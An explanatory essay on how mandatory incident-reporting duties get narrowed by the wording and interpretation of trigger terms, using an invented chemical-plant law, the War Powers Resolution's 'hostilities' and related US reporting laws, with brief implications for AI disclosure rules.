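# How mandatory incident reporting is narrowed by definition, and what that means for AI disclosure rules

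## What is a duty to report incidents, and where can it be narrowed?

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named body about an event or a fact within a set time. In the United States, airlines must report certain accidents to the aviation regulator, hospitals must report severe harm to patients to state agencies, and presidents must report to Congress when they send forces into "hostilities". Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, call this mandatory reporting. They distinguish it from voluntary reporting, which an authority encourages but does not require, and from citizen reporting, in which journalists, watchdogs and members of the public report what they notice.

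*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, South Korea and California (SB 53). Wei and Heim also studied incident reporting in nine older industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that it serves two aims, learning from accidents and holding someone to account for them. These aims conflict, because a company that expects a fine for what it reports has a reason not to report it. A mandatory duty takes away the option of simply staying silent, but a company may still be able to conclude that the law doesn't cover the event. That depends on the trigger term, the word or phrase in the law that decides whether the duty applies.

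### The parts of a duty

Suppose a state law requires the operator of a chemical plant to report any serious leak to the state safety agency within 24 hours of discovering it. A leak is serious if it releases more than 100 kilograms of a listed substance, but leaks during maintenance do not count. The agency may fine the operator up to $10,000 for each violation. This law has eight parts, and the wording of any one of them can eliminate the duty to report.

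| Part | In the invented law | How the duty can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The operator | The owner leases the plant to a contractor, and each regards the other as the operator |
| Triggering event | A leak | The gas left through a relief valve that opened as designed, and the company does not count that as a leak |
| Severity threshold | More than 100 kilograms | The leak comes to 95 kilograms |
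| Exclusion | Maintenance | A technician was changing a filter elsewhere on the site |
| Determination | The law names nobody, so the operator decides | The plant manager decides that the leak was not serious and tells no one |
| Clock | 24 hours from discovery | The company orders a three-month study and maintains that it has discovered nothing until the study ends |
| Recipient | The state safety agency | The manager telephones the fire brigade and considers the matter closed |
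| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | The fine is cheaper than the lawsuits a report would invite, so the company risks the fine |

A severity threshold can exclude most incidents from a reporting duty. Wei and Heim distinguish harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and mandatory duties generally cover only the more serious harm events. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused none. There is still a decent reason to set the threshold high, since an agency that receives reports of every minor incident will miss the serious ones.

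The determination is the decision about whether an event meets the trigger term. If the manager decides that the leak was serious, the agency receives a report that it can check. Otherwise the agency receives nothing, so it mostly doesn't find out when a manager has wrongly decided not to report.

Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness, since they usually run from when someone learns of the incident. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records of an incident, and a firm with few records can delay the start of the deadline for a long time. One answer is a phased duty, under which the company files a first, incomplete report soon after discovery and corrects it later. Even a willing company may have trouble working out whom to tell, because 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents alone, some of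 them duplicates.

The penalty for breaking a reporting duty can shrink while the rest of the duty stays the same. *Bittner v. United States* (2023) concerned a businessman who had failed to file proper annual reports on his foreign bank accounts. Nobody disputed that he owed the reports, but the law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each non-wilful violation, and the dispute was over how to count violations. The government counted one for each of the 272 accounts, for a total of $2.72 million. The Supreme Court counted one for each of the five yearly reports, which capped the penalty at $50,000.

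### Six moves

Those who would rather not report have a fairly small repertoire. Applied to the chemical plant, it looks like this:

1. **Give the event word a stricter meaning.** Only an escape through a broken pipe is a "leak".
2. **Split one event into several, or declare it ended.** A leak of 300 kilograms becomes four leaks of 75, with a pause after each.
3. **Rename the activity.** The plant was not leaking; it was carrying out "controlled venting".
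4. **Stretch an exclusion.** Any day with a technician on site is a day of maintenance.
5. **Keep control of the determination.** The manager decides, on files that no outsider sees.
6. **Delay, or never decide.** The internal inquiry stays open, and the clock never starts.

The moves are easy to combine. A company that decides for itself whether an event is reportable can make any of the others without having to defend it. Using them does not always show bad faith. A lawyer may be right to advise that a relief valve opening as designed is not a leak in the sense the legislators intended.

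### Narrow text, narrow reading and non-compliance

From the agency's side of the desk, three quite different failures look the same, because in each of them no report arrives.

The 95-kilogram leak is a case of narrow text because the trigger term excludes the event on any fair reading, so the company can avoid the duty without a clever interpretation. Suing the company would achieve nothing, and only the legislature can fix the problem, by changing the words. There is a similar real case in data-breach law. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then reported nothing even when the thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this gap.

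A duty to report can be narrowed by how someone interprets its trigger term, the term that defines which events must be reported. Under a narrow reading, the person applying the term takes it to cover fewer events than its wording could. The remedy is to give someone the authority to reject that reading. Rewording the term may also help, but the same lawyers will interpret the new wording. Ingber (2024), in *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, makes this objection to reforms of US war powers law, predicting that government lawyers will read any new statute the same way they read the old one.

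In plain non-compliance, a manager knows that 300 kilograms of a listed gas escaped from a cracked tank, knows that this is a serious leak, and files no report. Changing the definition of a serious leak would not help. Preventing this takes inspectors or whistleblowers to detect unreported leaks, and a penalty large enough to deter managers from hiding them.

Disputes often fall into more than one of these categories. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator left unclear which defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered requests in misleading language and denied that the problems were related to safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. The dispute began with a vague rule and continued with a narrow reading of it, but seems to have ended in conduct worse than a narrow reading.

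### Why narrow readings last

When a reporting duty falls on the US government itself, courts usually don't rule on what its terms mean, so a narrow reading can last.

A lawyer inside the executive branch is usually the first to interpret such a duty. The most important of these lawyers work in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a part of the Justice Department that advises the president and the agencies. In *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions*, OLC describes its core function as giving "controlling advice" on questions of law. If the Pentagon thinks an event is reportable and the White House does not, an OLC opinion settles the matter for both. *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an early 2025 commentary from Executive Functions, explains that the president usually delegates the power to interpret the law to the attorney general, who delegates it to OLC. OLC's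 answers then bind the branch's other lawyers, who are part of a legal workforce of more than 20,000. The president can overrule OLC but rarely has.

The legal basis for this arrangement is weaker than its reputation suggests. Clarke and Epps (2025), in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, trace it to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which required the attorney general to give opinions but did not make them binding. Early attorneys general mostly "recommended". In 1882, after Interior Department officials had been reluctant to follow an opinion, the attorney general told President Arthur that it was "advisory only". President Wilson ordered agencies to treat the attorney general's opinions as binding in 1918, during the war, and President Carter required most agencies to submit their legal disputes to the attorney general in 1979. Clarke and Epps conclude that neither order accounts for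 everything OLC now does, and that the rest is based on custom. President Trump provided a firmer legal basis in February 2025 with the order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees" and bars employees from presenting a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission.

Ingber argues that this system drifts toward approval over time. OLC seldom writes down a refusal, partly because an official who hears "no" drops the plan and no longer needs the advice. Later lawyers looking for precedents find mainly approvals and extend them a little further. The argument is persuasive about the written record, but it doesn't show that OLC approves whatever a president wants. Executive Functions reports that OLC often blocks presidential initiatives and that the White House had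 begun to sideline it in 2025. If that continues, the determination will be made by someone even closer to the person who owes the report.

Courts rarely intervene. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete personal injury, and hardly anyone suffers one when a report to Congress is missing. Judges also decline to rule on disputes that are not yet ripe and on "political questions", which they regard as matters for Congress and the president to settle. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress* counts eight suits by legislators between 1973 and early 2012. In seven, the courts never reached the merits, and in the eighth they did so only on a side issue.

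Two of the eight cases were directly about a report that a president had not filed. In *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), 29 members of Congress complained that at least 56 military advisers had been sent to El Salvador without a report. The judge held that whether the facts called for a report was a question for "congressional, not judicial, investigation". That ruling is somewhat circular, since the report was meant to give Congress the facts. In *Lowry v. Reagan* (1987), 110 members of the House asked a court to compel a report on naval escorts in the Persian Gulf, and the judge replied that their dispute was primarily with their fellow legislators.

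Judicial review remains possible. The judge in *Crockett* added that a court could step in if Congress resolved that a report was due and the president ignored it. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, notes that the Supreme Court narrowed the political question doctrine in 2012, when it held that judges must decide whether a president has violated a statute. Standing remains an obstacle, but Anderson thinks that soldiers whom a president sends into a conflict could overcome it more easily than legislators can. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* that NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, sued over the war with Iran in September 2026. Still, a government lawyer who picks a narrow reading today can reasonably expect that no judge will ever examine it.

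An agency can fine a company, by contrast, and if the company contests the fine, a judge will have to decide what the trigger term means. The company has an advantage in that dispute because of the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubt about a law that punishes people in favour of the person facing punishment, on the ground that people deserve fair warning. The rule can apply to doubt about a trigger term because the term decides who pays a penalty.

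It is hard to say how much the rule of lenity would help a company. Justice Gorsuch relied on it in *Bittner*, but only Justice Jackson joined that part of his opinion, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties*. The 5–4 majority relied on the statute's wording and context, because Congress had tied some penalties for wilful violations to individual accounts but had not done so for non-wilful ones. Lenity may tip a close case, but a company would be unwise to count on it for more.

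For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered, even where the judges would have read it differently. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If a company challenges an agency's broad reading of "serious leak" in a reporting statute, the agency can no longer win merely by showing that the phrase is ambiguous and its reading reasonable. The same is true when an agency reads the phrase narrowly to spare an industry or itself, provided that somebody with standing sues.

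The Congressional Research Service sets out the limits of this change in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). Courts may still give weight to an agency's view where they find it persuasive. Where Congress has expressly left a matter to an agency, for instance by telling it to define "serious", judges check only that the agency stayed within its bounds and reasoned properly. Because the decision instructs courts, it does not bind the executive branch when that branch interprets its own duties, so OLC's position is largely unchanged. The ruling also rests on a federal statute about the review of federal agencies, so California's courts need not follow it when they interpret SB 53.

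### The vocabulary of AI reporting

AI laws have the same eight parts as the law on chemical plants, but their terms are less familiar. The terms "frontier model" and "frontier developer" determine who must report. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, but legislators usually define it by the computing power used to train it, because they need something they can measure. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

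Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations before and after releasing a model to test whether it can do dangerous things and whether it will. For example, a tester might switch off a model's usual safeguards and ask it to break into a practice computer network, to see the full extent of its skill. Such tests normally take place in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world so that the model's actions affect nothing real. But a single wrong network setting can connect a sandbox to the internet.

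Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write software, run experiments or help train its successor while no customer knows it exists. If a reporting duty covers only models on the market, an accident with an internally deployed model falls outside it on any fair reading, so this is a case of narrow text, like the 95-kilogram leak.

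## How did presidents narrow the word "hostilities"?

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto. The war in Vietnam had begun with presidents sending military "advisors" on their own authority, and it grew to include a bombing campaign in Cambodia that the executive branch hid from Congress. Legislators wanted presidents to report promptly when they sent forces into a fight, and to end the fight after 60 days unless Congress had approved it. Both requirements depend on the word "hostilities", which the law leaves undefined. Since 1975, executive branch lawyers have read the word more narrowly than its drafters explained it. In 2011, 2025 and 2026, administrations announced around the time the 60 days ran out that an operation did not count as hostilities, or no longer did.

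### One word, two duties

When Congress has not declared war, section 4(a) requires the president to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours if US forces enter hostilities, or a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The same duty arises if forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, or if reinforcements substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already there. The report must explain why the president sent the forces, on what legal authority, and how large and how long the operation is likely to be. While the operation lasts, the president must update Congress at least every six months.

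The 60-day limit in Section 5(b) applies only to actual or imminent hostilities. It runs from the day the president submits the report or the day the report was due, whichever is earlier, so on paper a president can't delay the deadline by not reporting. After 60 days, the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline. A president who needs more time to bring troops out safely may take another 30 days. The limit takes effect without a vote in Congress.

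The War Powers Resolution originally also let Congress order forces out of hostilities at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision of another law in *INS v. Chadha*, and lawyers now widely regard this part of the War Powers Resolution as unconstitutional. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which a president can veto. The 60-day limit is therefore the law's main restraint on any president with the support of just over a third of one chamber, which is enough to block a veto override.

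A candid report therefore constrains the president. Suppose a president orders air strikes and reports on 1 March that US forces have entered hostilities. The president must then win a vote in Congress by 30 April or stop the strikes. If the president reports only that combat-equipped forces have entered a foreign country, Congress may learn much the same facts, but the report triggers no deadline.

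The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered the new word somewhat broader. Brian Finucane and Tess Bridgeman, both former government lawyers, quote the committee's 1973 report in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*. The committee defined hostilities to include fighting that had begun and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Hostilities were imminent if there was a clear potential for either fighting or such a confrontation. But the committee put these definitions in the report that accompanied the bill, not in the bill itself.

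Presidents usually avoid citing the hostilities clause of the War Powers Resolution, section 4(a)(1), in their reports to Congress. *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman, 2020) covers the 105 reports that presidents had filed by the end of 2019. Only one of them named the clause. That was President Ford's letter of May 1975 on the rescue of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized. Bridgeman's researchers judged that another 37 reports also fell under the clause, based on the text of each letter and the executive branch's own interpretations. By July 2025 the number of reports had passed 120, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology*, and presidents still rarely identified the clause they were reporting under.

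In a typical letter, the president describes the operation and says the report is "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution, which avoids conceding that the law required anything. Congress then has to work out whether the 60-day deadline applies. The next update under the Resolution is not due for six months, about four months after that deadline would have passed. Congress did not add a separate duty to report individual incidents until 2023 (50 U.S.C. 1543a).

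### From "exchanges of fire" to "harm's way"

The first narrow reading came within two years, in 1975, when lawyers at the State and Defense Departments sent Congress a working definition that officials have repeated ever since. Hostilities meant that US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Imminent hostilities meant "a serious risk from hostile fire to the safety of United States forces". The committee had counted a standoff with no shooting as hostilities, but the 1975 definition of hostilities requires shooting, and the word "exchanges" suggests that both sides must fire.

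President Reagan's administration read the word even more narrowly. It sent more than 1,000 Marines to Lebanon for what it called non-combat operations, and it appeared to deny that they were in actual or imminent hostilities even after hostile fire killed or wounded some of them in August 1983. Congress responded with a law that declared the clock had started and authorised the mission for 18 more months. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed OLC, recounts this history in Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* and calls the law a rare congressional victory.

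Four years later the same administration reported a series of clashes without reaching day 60. It had put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the US flag and sent warships to protect them from Iran. It reported six clashes between 24 September 1987 and 14 July 1988, and Reagan wrote "we regard this incident as closed", or similar words, in each of the last three letters. If each clash is a separate event, each has its own 60-day limit, and a conflict can last almost ten months without reaching one. Finucane calls this "salami slicing". When US lawyers later defended the use of force before the International Court of Justice, they argued the opposite and asked the court to judge it against a "recurring pattern of attacks".

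Later presidents used the same method. President Clinton's administration argued in 1993 that "intermittent" fighting in Somalia did not count towards a limit meant for sustained hostilities. President Obama sent a series of separate letters in 2014 on air strikes against the Islamic State, and President Biden's administration did much the same for its strikes on Iran-backed militias between October 2023 and January 2024.

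The 2011 Libya operation raised the question of how intense fighting had to be to count as hostilities. Obama reported the air campaign to Congress when it began, and US aircraft and drones were still bombing on day 60. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told Congress that the operation did not amount to hostilities because its mission, exposure of US forces, risk of escalation and military means were all limited. US forces played a "supporting role" in a NATO operation under a UN Security Council resolution. There were no American ground troops to come under attack or draw the US deeper into the conflict, and Libyan forces posed no effective threat to the aircraft. The bombing was limited to suppressing air defences and hitting particular targets with drones.

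Koh relied on the factors in combination, without assigning a weight or number to any one, so it is hard to say how much bombing would have counted as hostilities. OLC thought the limit applied, but Obama sided with Koh, one of the few times a president has overruled that office. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved legislation, with support from both parties, stating that the operations were hostilities. John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, warned Obama that the administration would be breaking the law unless it obtained authorisation or withdrew.

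By 2025 only one of the four factors remained. On 2 September President Trump's administration began destroying boats it accused of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and, later, the Pacific. It reported the first strike on 4 September, within the 48-hour deadline, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) confirms. The dispute was about the time limit, which would expire on 3 November. By 2 November the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. By then T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had told a small group of lawmakers that the law did not stop the strikes from continuing, the Daily Herald reported.

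An anonymous official explained the reasoning to the Washington Examiner, saying that even on its broadest understanding, the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, and the people on the boats could not reach the ships. Under this test, only the danger to Americans matters, regardless of how many strikes there are or how many people they kill. Outsiders have had to rely on such summaries. CNN reported that Gaiser was drawing on a classified OLC opinion. When the administration published OLC's memorandum on its January 2026 operation in Venezuela, Just Security pointed out that the boat-strike opinion was still secret.

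The position was hard to reconcile with others the administration had taken. It had told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels, yet the 1973 committee had chosen "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict". Finucane and Bridgeman add that the report of 4 September only makes sense under the hostilities clause, because no US forces had entered a foreign country or reinforced a contingent in one. On their account, the administration treated the same kind of strike as hostilities in September but not in November.

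In the war with Iran, there had undeniably been hostilities. Trump ordered the first strikes on 28 February 2026 and, as Manes (2026) records in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*, sent his report on 2 March. The 60 days ended on 1 May. That day Trump (2026) wrote to Congress that he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, that there had been "no exchange of fire" since, and that the hostilities that began in February "have terminated". The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put the theory more loosely, telling senators that in a ceasefire the clock "pauses or stops". A paused clock would resume at the old count if fighting restarted, but stopping it for good could allow a new 60 days.

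Trump's letter did not mention that the US Navy had blockaded Iranian ports since 13 April, or that on 19 April a US destroyer had fired several rounds into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, before Marines seized it. A lawyer might argue that one ship firing on another is not an "exchange", but that became harder to argue on 5 May, when General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. On 7 May the United States bombed the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios, in *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026), that this did not restart the war.

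Two months later, Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July. *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that his administration regarded the letter as opening a new 60-day window. According to Roll Call, the letter was dated 10 July, apparently a day late, and described the July strikes as "defensive" and "limited". Counted from 10 July, the window closed around 8 September, or 8 October with the 30-day extension. On 24 November, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) described the war as "still being pursued".

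### One campaign under each reading

Applying each reading to the same invented case is the easiest way to compare them. US drones strike militia camps in a foreign country every other day for 30 days. The drone crews are in Nevada, no US personnel go near the country, and nobody shoots back.

| Reading | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, 1973 | Fighting has begun, or a confrontation carries a clear and present danger of it | Hostilities from the first strike. The president owes a report within 48 hours, and nearly half of the 60 days have gone by the end of the month |
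| State and Defense letter, 1975 | US units exchange fire with opposing units | No exchange, so no hostilities. No risk from hostile fire, so none imminent. The hostilities clause requires no report and no clock starts |
| Separate incidents, 1987–88 | Each clash is its own event and closes when the shooting stops | Fifteen events and fifteen reports. Each clock stops almost as soon as it starts |
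| Koh on Libya, 2011 | Mission, exposure, escalation risk and means are all limited | Probably not hostilities, though the president lacks Libya's NATO mission and UN resolution |
| OLC on the boat strikes, 2025 | The operation puts US personnel in harm's way | Not hostilities, however many strikes follow |
| Trump on Iran, 2026 | Hostilities end when the exchange of fire ends | If the strikes were hostilities at all, a ceasefire on day 31 terminates them. A strike on day 40 opens a new 60 days |

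Under the committee's explanation, the 60-day deadline takes effect if the strikes continue. Under every later reading, the president can avoid it, if necessary by pausing the strikes for a few days. The 2025 test goes furthest because it also removes the need for a report under the hostilities clause. The administration used the test only to avoid the time limit, but if strikes don't count as hostilities on day 60, the same reasoning excludes them from day one.

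Presidents have not always followed the 1975 wording. Clinton reported cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama reported strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump reported strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Finucane, in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, lists these as attacks from a distance that presidents treated as hostilities.

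### What the deadline does to the report

Those attacks were also over quickly. Of the 38 reports that Bridgeman's researchers placed under the hostilities clause, 17 concerned operations lasting one or two days. A president could be candid about these because they would end long before the 60-day deadline. The Libya campaign and the boat strikes went on longer, and as the deadline approached, the administrations adopted a narrower meaning of "hostilities."

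This is decent evidence that presidents read "hostilities" narrowly more to avoid the deadline than to avoid informing Congress. Bridgeman finds that presidents since Nixon have largely complied with the reporting rules and have not challenged them, while some administrations have contested the time limit. Ruhl (2026) argues in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that the Resolution now works mainly as a "minimal reporting framework". The reporting rules, which constrain presidents little, have survived, although the reports are vaguer than they should be.

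Congress also left two other terms in section 4(a) undefined, "equipped for combat" and "substantially enlarge". They trigger the same 48-hour report, but no deadline follows from it. The executive branch has a convenient reading here too, counting forces as combat-equipped only if they carry weapons that take a crew to operate, such as mortars. Yet the Reiss Center on Law and Security sees less at stake in these terms than in "hostilities", whose meaning people contest largely because of the 60-day clock. The comparison is imperfect because hostilities are the gravest thing a president can report, and people would probably argue about the word even if no deadline depended on it.

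Presidents can also escape the deadline through the law's exceptions. It does not apply to hostilities that Congress has authorised. After his series of separate letters in 2014, Obama announced, within the first 60 days, that the authorisation Congress had passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 covered the campaign against the Islamic State. Bridgeman raises the possibility that the deadline gave the administration a reason to read an old authorisation too broadly. Trump has also tried using a different term. At an event in Florida on 1 May 2026, he said "We're in a war", and indicated that advisers had told him to call it a "military operation" to avoid legal problems.

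By July 2026 the incentive had reversed. If hostilities can end and begin again, a new report gives the president 60 more days instead of bringing a deadline closer.

### The executive's case

The government's lawyers have a better case than this history may suggest. Congress had the committee's broad explanation and could have written it into the law as a definition. Finucane and Bridgeman concede that it would then have been on much stronger footing. Koh told Congress that "hostilities" was an "ambiguous standard" and that the legislators of 1973 had "no fixed view" of what it covered. The committee's version could also plausibly cover a destroyer shadowing an unfriendly navy, and few legislators would want the law to require the ship's withdrawal after 60 days. Goldsmith, a critic of the recent readings, calls the Resolution's language loose and "at times overbroad".

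Past practice helps the executive too. Courts have never enforced the Resolution, so lawyers interpret it by looking at what earlier presidents did and what Congress tolerated. Congress did not stop the tanker escorts or force an end to the bombing of Libya. A lawyer can call this acquiescence, meaning that Congress has accepted presidents' readings by living with them for decades.

A lawyer who suspects that the Resolution's time limit is unconstitutional also has a respectable reason to prefer a narrow reading of "hostilities", because it avoids the constitutional question. In April 1975 Antonin Scalia, then head of OLC, advised that Ford could send troops to evacuate people from South Vietnam. Scalia admitted that one section of the Resolution "would clearly prevent" this, but relied on another that disclaims any intent to narrow the president's constitutional powers. In 1984 Theodore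 Olson, a later head of the office, wrote that the executive branch had never accepted the Resolution as a "legally binding definition" of presidential authority to deploy forces. An official cited Olson's opinion in defence of the boat strikes, according to Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits*.

Goldsmith calls the reading in the letter of 1 May "wrong but not crazy", and he can see how a lawyer could build it from precedent. The lawyer would take from the tanker war the idea that a ceasefire closes one event, so that any later fighting is new. The lawyer would take from Libya the idea that violence can fall below the threshold for hostilities. The fighting with Iran nominally stopped altogether on 7 April, whereas bombs were still falling on Libya when Obama's 60 days ran out. Goldsmith thinks the clock would have stopped if the ceasefire had been a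 real peace followed by a withdrawal.

### The replies

Goldsmith rejects the reading mainly because the trigger also covers situations where hostilities are clearly imminent, so the clock keeps running through a complete pause in the fighting if US forces remain in such a situation. After 7 April the United States was blockading Iranian ports and building up its forces, and Trump was threatening to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran. This objection is hard to answer because it holds even if the shooting had stopped.

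Thirty-eight senators went further in a letter published in June (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026), arguing that the blockade was itself hostilities. OLC had already called a blockade a belligerent act in 1962, though President Kennedy called his own blockade of Cuba that year a "quarantine". In May 2026, the US commander in the region acknowledged to senators that an armed conflict with Iran continued because of the blockade. The letter's signers wrote that the 60-day clock "does not have a pause button" and asked Trump to publish the OLC opinion behind his claim.

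Finucane argues against the boat-strike test by citing the bombing of Cambodia, which angered Congress in 1973. Clement Zablocki, one of the Resolution's main architects, said that the executive's insistence on the bombing regardless of Congress had helped the bill along, so Congress is very unlikely to have meant the law to exclude air strikes. OLC could reply that the bombers over Cambodia had crews aboard and the drones do not, but it would then have to explain why Clinton reported his cruise missile strikes, which also involved no crews. Finucane warns that the test could weaken more than the time limit. Congress's fast procedure for ordering forces home also uses the word "hostilities", so a president could claim that a resolution passed under it does not apply to strikes from a distance.

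OLC's own opinions weaken the constitutional argument. The office accepted in 1980 that Congress may, as a general matter, impose a 60-day limit, and in 1993 it found the limit constitutional in most circumstances. Koh told Congress in 2011 that the Obama administration was not challenging the Resolution. Trump told reporters "I don't think it's constitutional" on the day of his letter, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*, but he left the argument out of the letter. Goldsmith presumes that the Trump administration feared the reaction in Congress. A narrow reading of "hostilities" avoided that fight because Trump could keep the forces in place while professing to respect the law.

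Finucane notes that Rebecca Ingber and Jessica Thibodeau, also former State Department lawyers, had predicted that the administration would find such a way around the Resolution. Koh relied on four limits to argue that the Libya operation fell outside the law. In 2025 the administration relied only on the absence of danger to Americans, a test Finucane considers more permissive than Koh's. This change fits Ingber's argument that each approval becomes a precedent for a slightly larger one. Nobody has shown that OLC based the 2025 position on Koh's, though, and the official who defended the boat strikes cited opinions from the Reagan and Clinton years.

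Congress's acquiescence is more doubtful than the executive's lawyers admit. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL points out that both chambers passed a resolution in 2019 that counted refuelling other countries' aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and another in 2020 that counted the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both. In June 2026, for the first time since 1973, both chambers used a concurrent resolution to direct a president to remove forces from hostilities, as Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. The Senate passed it 50–48, but it lacked the force of law.

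Goldsmith expects presidents to keep interpreting "hostilities" opportunistically until Congress makes it painful, for instance by cutting off money. Congress lacks the votes to do that. On 19 November the Senate rejected another Iran resolution by 48 to 51, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Anderson calculates that they will still be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

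## Which other government reporting duties were narrowed, and did Congress's repairs work?

The executive branch relied on definitions in two reporting laws, one on agreements with foreign governments and one on complaints by intelligence employees, to keep documents from Congress. Congress later rewrote both laws. It has never changed the word "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution, but in December 2023, after the other two rewrites, it added a second duty to report military incidents, with broader wording and no deadline for withdrawal. In a fourth case, a bank regulator did not report data breaches until its inspector general objected. Congress's new wording brought it some documents it would not otherwise have received, but did much less about late reports.

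### A second duty to report attacks

Section 1543a of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to report to six congressional committees within 48 hours of "any incident" in which US forces are involved in an attack or hostilities. The report must give the legal authority for the operation, the date, place and length of the incident, the other parties, the mission of the US forces, and the number of combatant and civilian casualties. President Biden delegated this duty to the secretary of defense in February 2024.

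Congress wrote this section before the boat strikes and the war with Iran, yet its wording rules out most of the arguments the Trump administration later made about "hostilities".

| 1973 wording | 2023 wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Forces "are introduced" | Forces "are involved" | A president introduces forces by sending them somewhere. Troops attacked at a base they have occupied for years are involved in an incident even if nobody has just sent them there |
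| "into hostilities" | "in an attack or hostilities" | A drone strike on people who cannot shoot back is an attack, whatever "hostilities" means |
| No equivalent | "whether in an offensive or defensive capacity" | Calling a strike defensive makes no difference |
| "imminent involvement in hostilities" | No equivalent | The newer duty is narrower here, because a standoff without an attack needs no report |
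| "In the absence of a declaration of war" | No equivalent | The duty continues in a declared war |

The hypothetical month of fifteen drone strikes on militia camps would require no reports under the hostilities clause, on the 1975 reading of "hostilities", but fifteen under section 1543a. A lawyer who wanted to file fewer could try to count the whole month as one "incident", since the section does not define the word. Reagan's lawyers did the reverse in the tanker war, treating events as separate because it suited them.

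The Pentagon can describe an attack to Congress in a report under section 1543a without starting the 60-day clock for withdrawal. A president whose real objection is to that deadline therefore has little reason to resist this reporting duty.

The president need not file in two cases. The first is when a report under the 1973 law covers the same incident within 48 hours. The second is when the president determined beforehand that the forces would be acting under a specific authorisation from Congress, and reported that determination under section 1549, a separate law about the legal basis for using force.

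Under this wording, the administration probably owed Congress many reports. Trump's September 2025 letter covered the first boat strike, but each later strike was also an attack, whether or not it endangered Americans. During the ceasefire with Iran, the shots fired into the *Touska* and the ten or more Iranian attacks on US forces also look like reportable incidents. The 10 July 2026 letter came too late to remove the need for a separate report on the fighting that had resumed on 7 July.

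The public record does not settle whether the Pentagon filed any of these reports. The law requires the Pentagon to send them to committees but does not require anyone to publish them, so the Pentagon may have filed reports that the public cannot see.

The history of two related duties gives some reason for doubt. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Tracking Protection of Civilians Through the NDAA* traces both through the annual defence authorisation acts. In 2017 Congress required the executive branch to explain its legal and policy framework for using force, and to report changes within 30 days. In 2019 it made that report, now required by section 1549, annual and added a list of the forces covered by the authorisation passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The same year it created section 1550, which requires a report every 180 days on what the military has done under that authorisation.

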